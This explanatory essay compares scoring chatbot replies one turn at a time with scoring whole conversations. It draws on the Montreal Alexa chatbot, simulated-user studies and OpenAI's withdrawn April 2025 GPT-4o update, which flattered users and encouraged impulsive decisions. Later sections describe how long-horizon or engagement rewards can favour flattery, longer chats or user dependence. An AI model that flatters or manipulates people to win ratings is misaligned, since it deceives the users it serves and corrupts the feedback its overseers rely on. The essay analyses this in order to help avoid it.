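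In another experiment, a language model held five-turn chats with simulated children and experts. The model could lean towards helpfulness or harmlessness, and a larger model judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Using these final judgements to choose the balance for each type of user worked best. Optimizing single turns could make the conversation worse, because harmful replies that seemed acceptable one at a time added up. However, the alternatives used the same balance for every user, so the comparison does not separate the effect of judging whole conversations from the effect of personalization.

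### An early test on real users

Before large language models, a Montreal team tested both kinds of scoring with members of the public. Its chatbot made small talk with owners of Amazon's Alexa devices during a university competition in 2017. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which 22 programs could each propose a reply and a scoring network usually chose one of the proposals. This is close to best-of-N, except that the candidates came from different programs.

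The team wanted the network to account for the whole conversation. If a user wants to talk about politics, a joke may please them for one turn, but the chatbot can't keep up a political debate afterwards. A short news item is less fun but may lead to factual questions that the chatbot can answer.

One version of the network learned from nearly 200,000 crowdworker ratings of single replies. Others learned from the score users gave at the end of a conversation, or from a simplified simulation of how conversations develop. Even in the simulation, later rewards counted for little, because the largest discount factor the team tried was 0.5. At that setting, a reward three turns later counted for an eighth of its value.

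The team's full technical report, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), describes a clear failure of the one-turn ratings. Crowdworkers often overrated generic replies that would suit any topic. Such a reply is acceptable once but annoying when the chatbot keeps repeating it. The team lowered the ratings of these replies by hand before training.

The team also measured how well a reply and its context predicted the user's final score, which ran from 1 to 5. The inputs included the predicted crowdworker rating, the length of the conversation so far and signs that the user was confused. On conversations held out from training, the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the final scores. Their squared error was 0.96, which is 3% lower than the 0.99 from guessing the average every time.

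This only weakly supports using scores for single replies to predict how a conversation ends, and it is also a reason to be cautious about final scores. The training set had only 3,255 examples. A single misunderstanding at the end, speech recognition errors or the user's mood could ruin the score of an excellent conversation. Users who gave up early often left no score. A reply may therefore have mattered a great deal even if the final score hardly reflects it.

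The team randomly assigned users to the scoring methods to compare them. The first experiment collected about 200 scores per method. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1, so the difference between two methods' average scores had a standard error of 0.10. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 points four times out of five would take about 1,600 scores per method.

The best version in these experiments averaged 3.15, while the average for all teams in the competition was 2.92. Serban and colleagues attribute much of this result to reinforcement learning from recorded conversations. Comparing the teams' averages can't confirm this, because their chatbots differed in many ways besides how they scored replies.

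### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which rate each response. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

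Automated evaluations before release looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery specifically. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

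OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The diagnosis is the company's own, and neither account describes an experiment in which considering a longer period of use removed the flattery. A more specific test or more attention to the expert testers might have been enough without that change.

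This failure also came from training rather than from selection at deployment. Reinforcement learning changed the model, whereas best-of-N would have left it unchanged and could have made a flattering answer at most N times as likely. But a reward model built on the same thumbs-up data would plausibly rank flattering candidates too high. The A/B test would be a poor safeguard in that case as well, because the people who enjoy flattery also supply the feedback.

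### How far to trust simulated users

All the comparisons of horizons above used simulated users, except the Alexa experiments and the study with 201 people. Simulated users may be more patient than real ones and better at describing problems. If the same simulator is also used in the final test, as in the routing experiments, the assistant's score is raised by learning how the simulator behaves.

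The emotional-support study is more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen model as both user and judge in training and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles in the test, and the gains remained. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the average test scores by at most 2.7 points. These results make it unlikely that the assistant merely adapted to one model's quirks, but it could still have adapted to habits that all these models share, such as answering every question politely.

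Zhang and colleagues used simulated users who always cooperated, and they describe their results on vague requests as a likely upper bound. Real users sometimes change the subject or refuse to elaborate. They may also work out what they want only during the conversation, whereas the simulated users had a fixed list of preferences for the assistant to uncover.

The simulator's errors about users matter more when the decision is close. In the spreadsheet example, if everyone stays, reply C remains the better choice as long as more than 38% of users give a useful answer, well below the assumed 90%. A simulator could greatly overestimate how many users give useful answers and still choose correctly. If C's lead were only 0.02, a small error about users' patience could reverse the choice. A developer can check the simulator with a small test, sending C to a few hundred real users and counting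 how many answer and how many leave.

### When the long-term target is harmful

Predicting how a conversation ends, even perfectly, does not help if the developer measures the wrong outcome. Companies can easily record how long people chat and whether they come back. Irvine and colleagues selected chatbot replies in 2023 to raise retention, and the Montreal team counted its long conversations, which averaged 14.5 to 16 turns, as a success. These measures are reasonable for small talk. But when a user needs help with a broken spreadsheet, the best conversation may be one correct reply, after which the user closes the window. A system that maximizes the number of messages would learn to avoid that reply.

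The emotional-support experiments show a milder version of this problem. When the researchers moved all the weight from immediate to long-run progress, conversations lengthened from 26.9 to 32.3 turns on average, but the number of cases the model passed rose only from 8.0 to 8.4 out of 30. Zhang and colleagues consider longer conversations desirable here because support often takes time. That may be right, but an assistant that was making people dependent on it would produce the same increase. CollabLLM's reward instead discourages length, since every extra token lowers the score.

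Scoring over a longer horizon can rank flattery above honesty even when one-turn scores rank honesty higher. Suppose an honest reply is rated 0.68 and a flattering one 0.60, but the flattery puts the user in a generous mood that adds 0.05 to each of the next ten ratings. Without discounting, the flattering reply's total is 0.42 higher, because the system now gets credit for changing the person who supplies the ratings. Under these numbers, emphasizing long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned, would make the problem worse.

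Measuring over a still longer period doesn't necessarily fix this. Rastogi and colleagues simulated one group of users who always benefited from more weekly visits and another who stopped benefiting beyond a certain level. The policy that maximized weekly visits was good only for the first group. The system could learn the difference only because the researchers gave it a separate long-term reward that reflected what each group wanted.

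For the spreadsheet assistant, a better target would be whether the total is correct the next day, with a deduction for the time the user spent on it. Flattery doesn't change the total, and a needless question takes up more of the user's time. This is harder to measure than clicks or return visits because someone has to check the file or ask the user. The developer could check a small sample of conversations to find out whether the ordinary one-turn scores favor the right replies.
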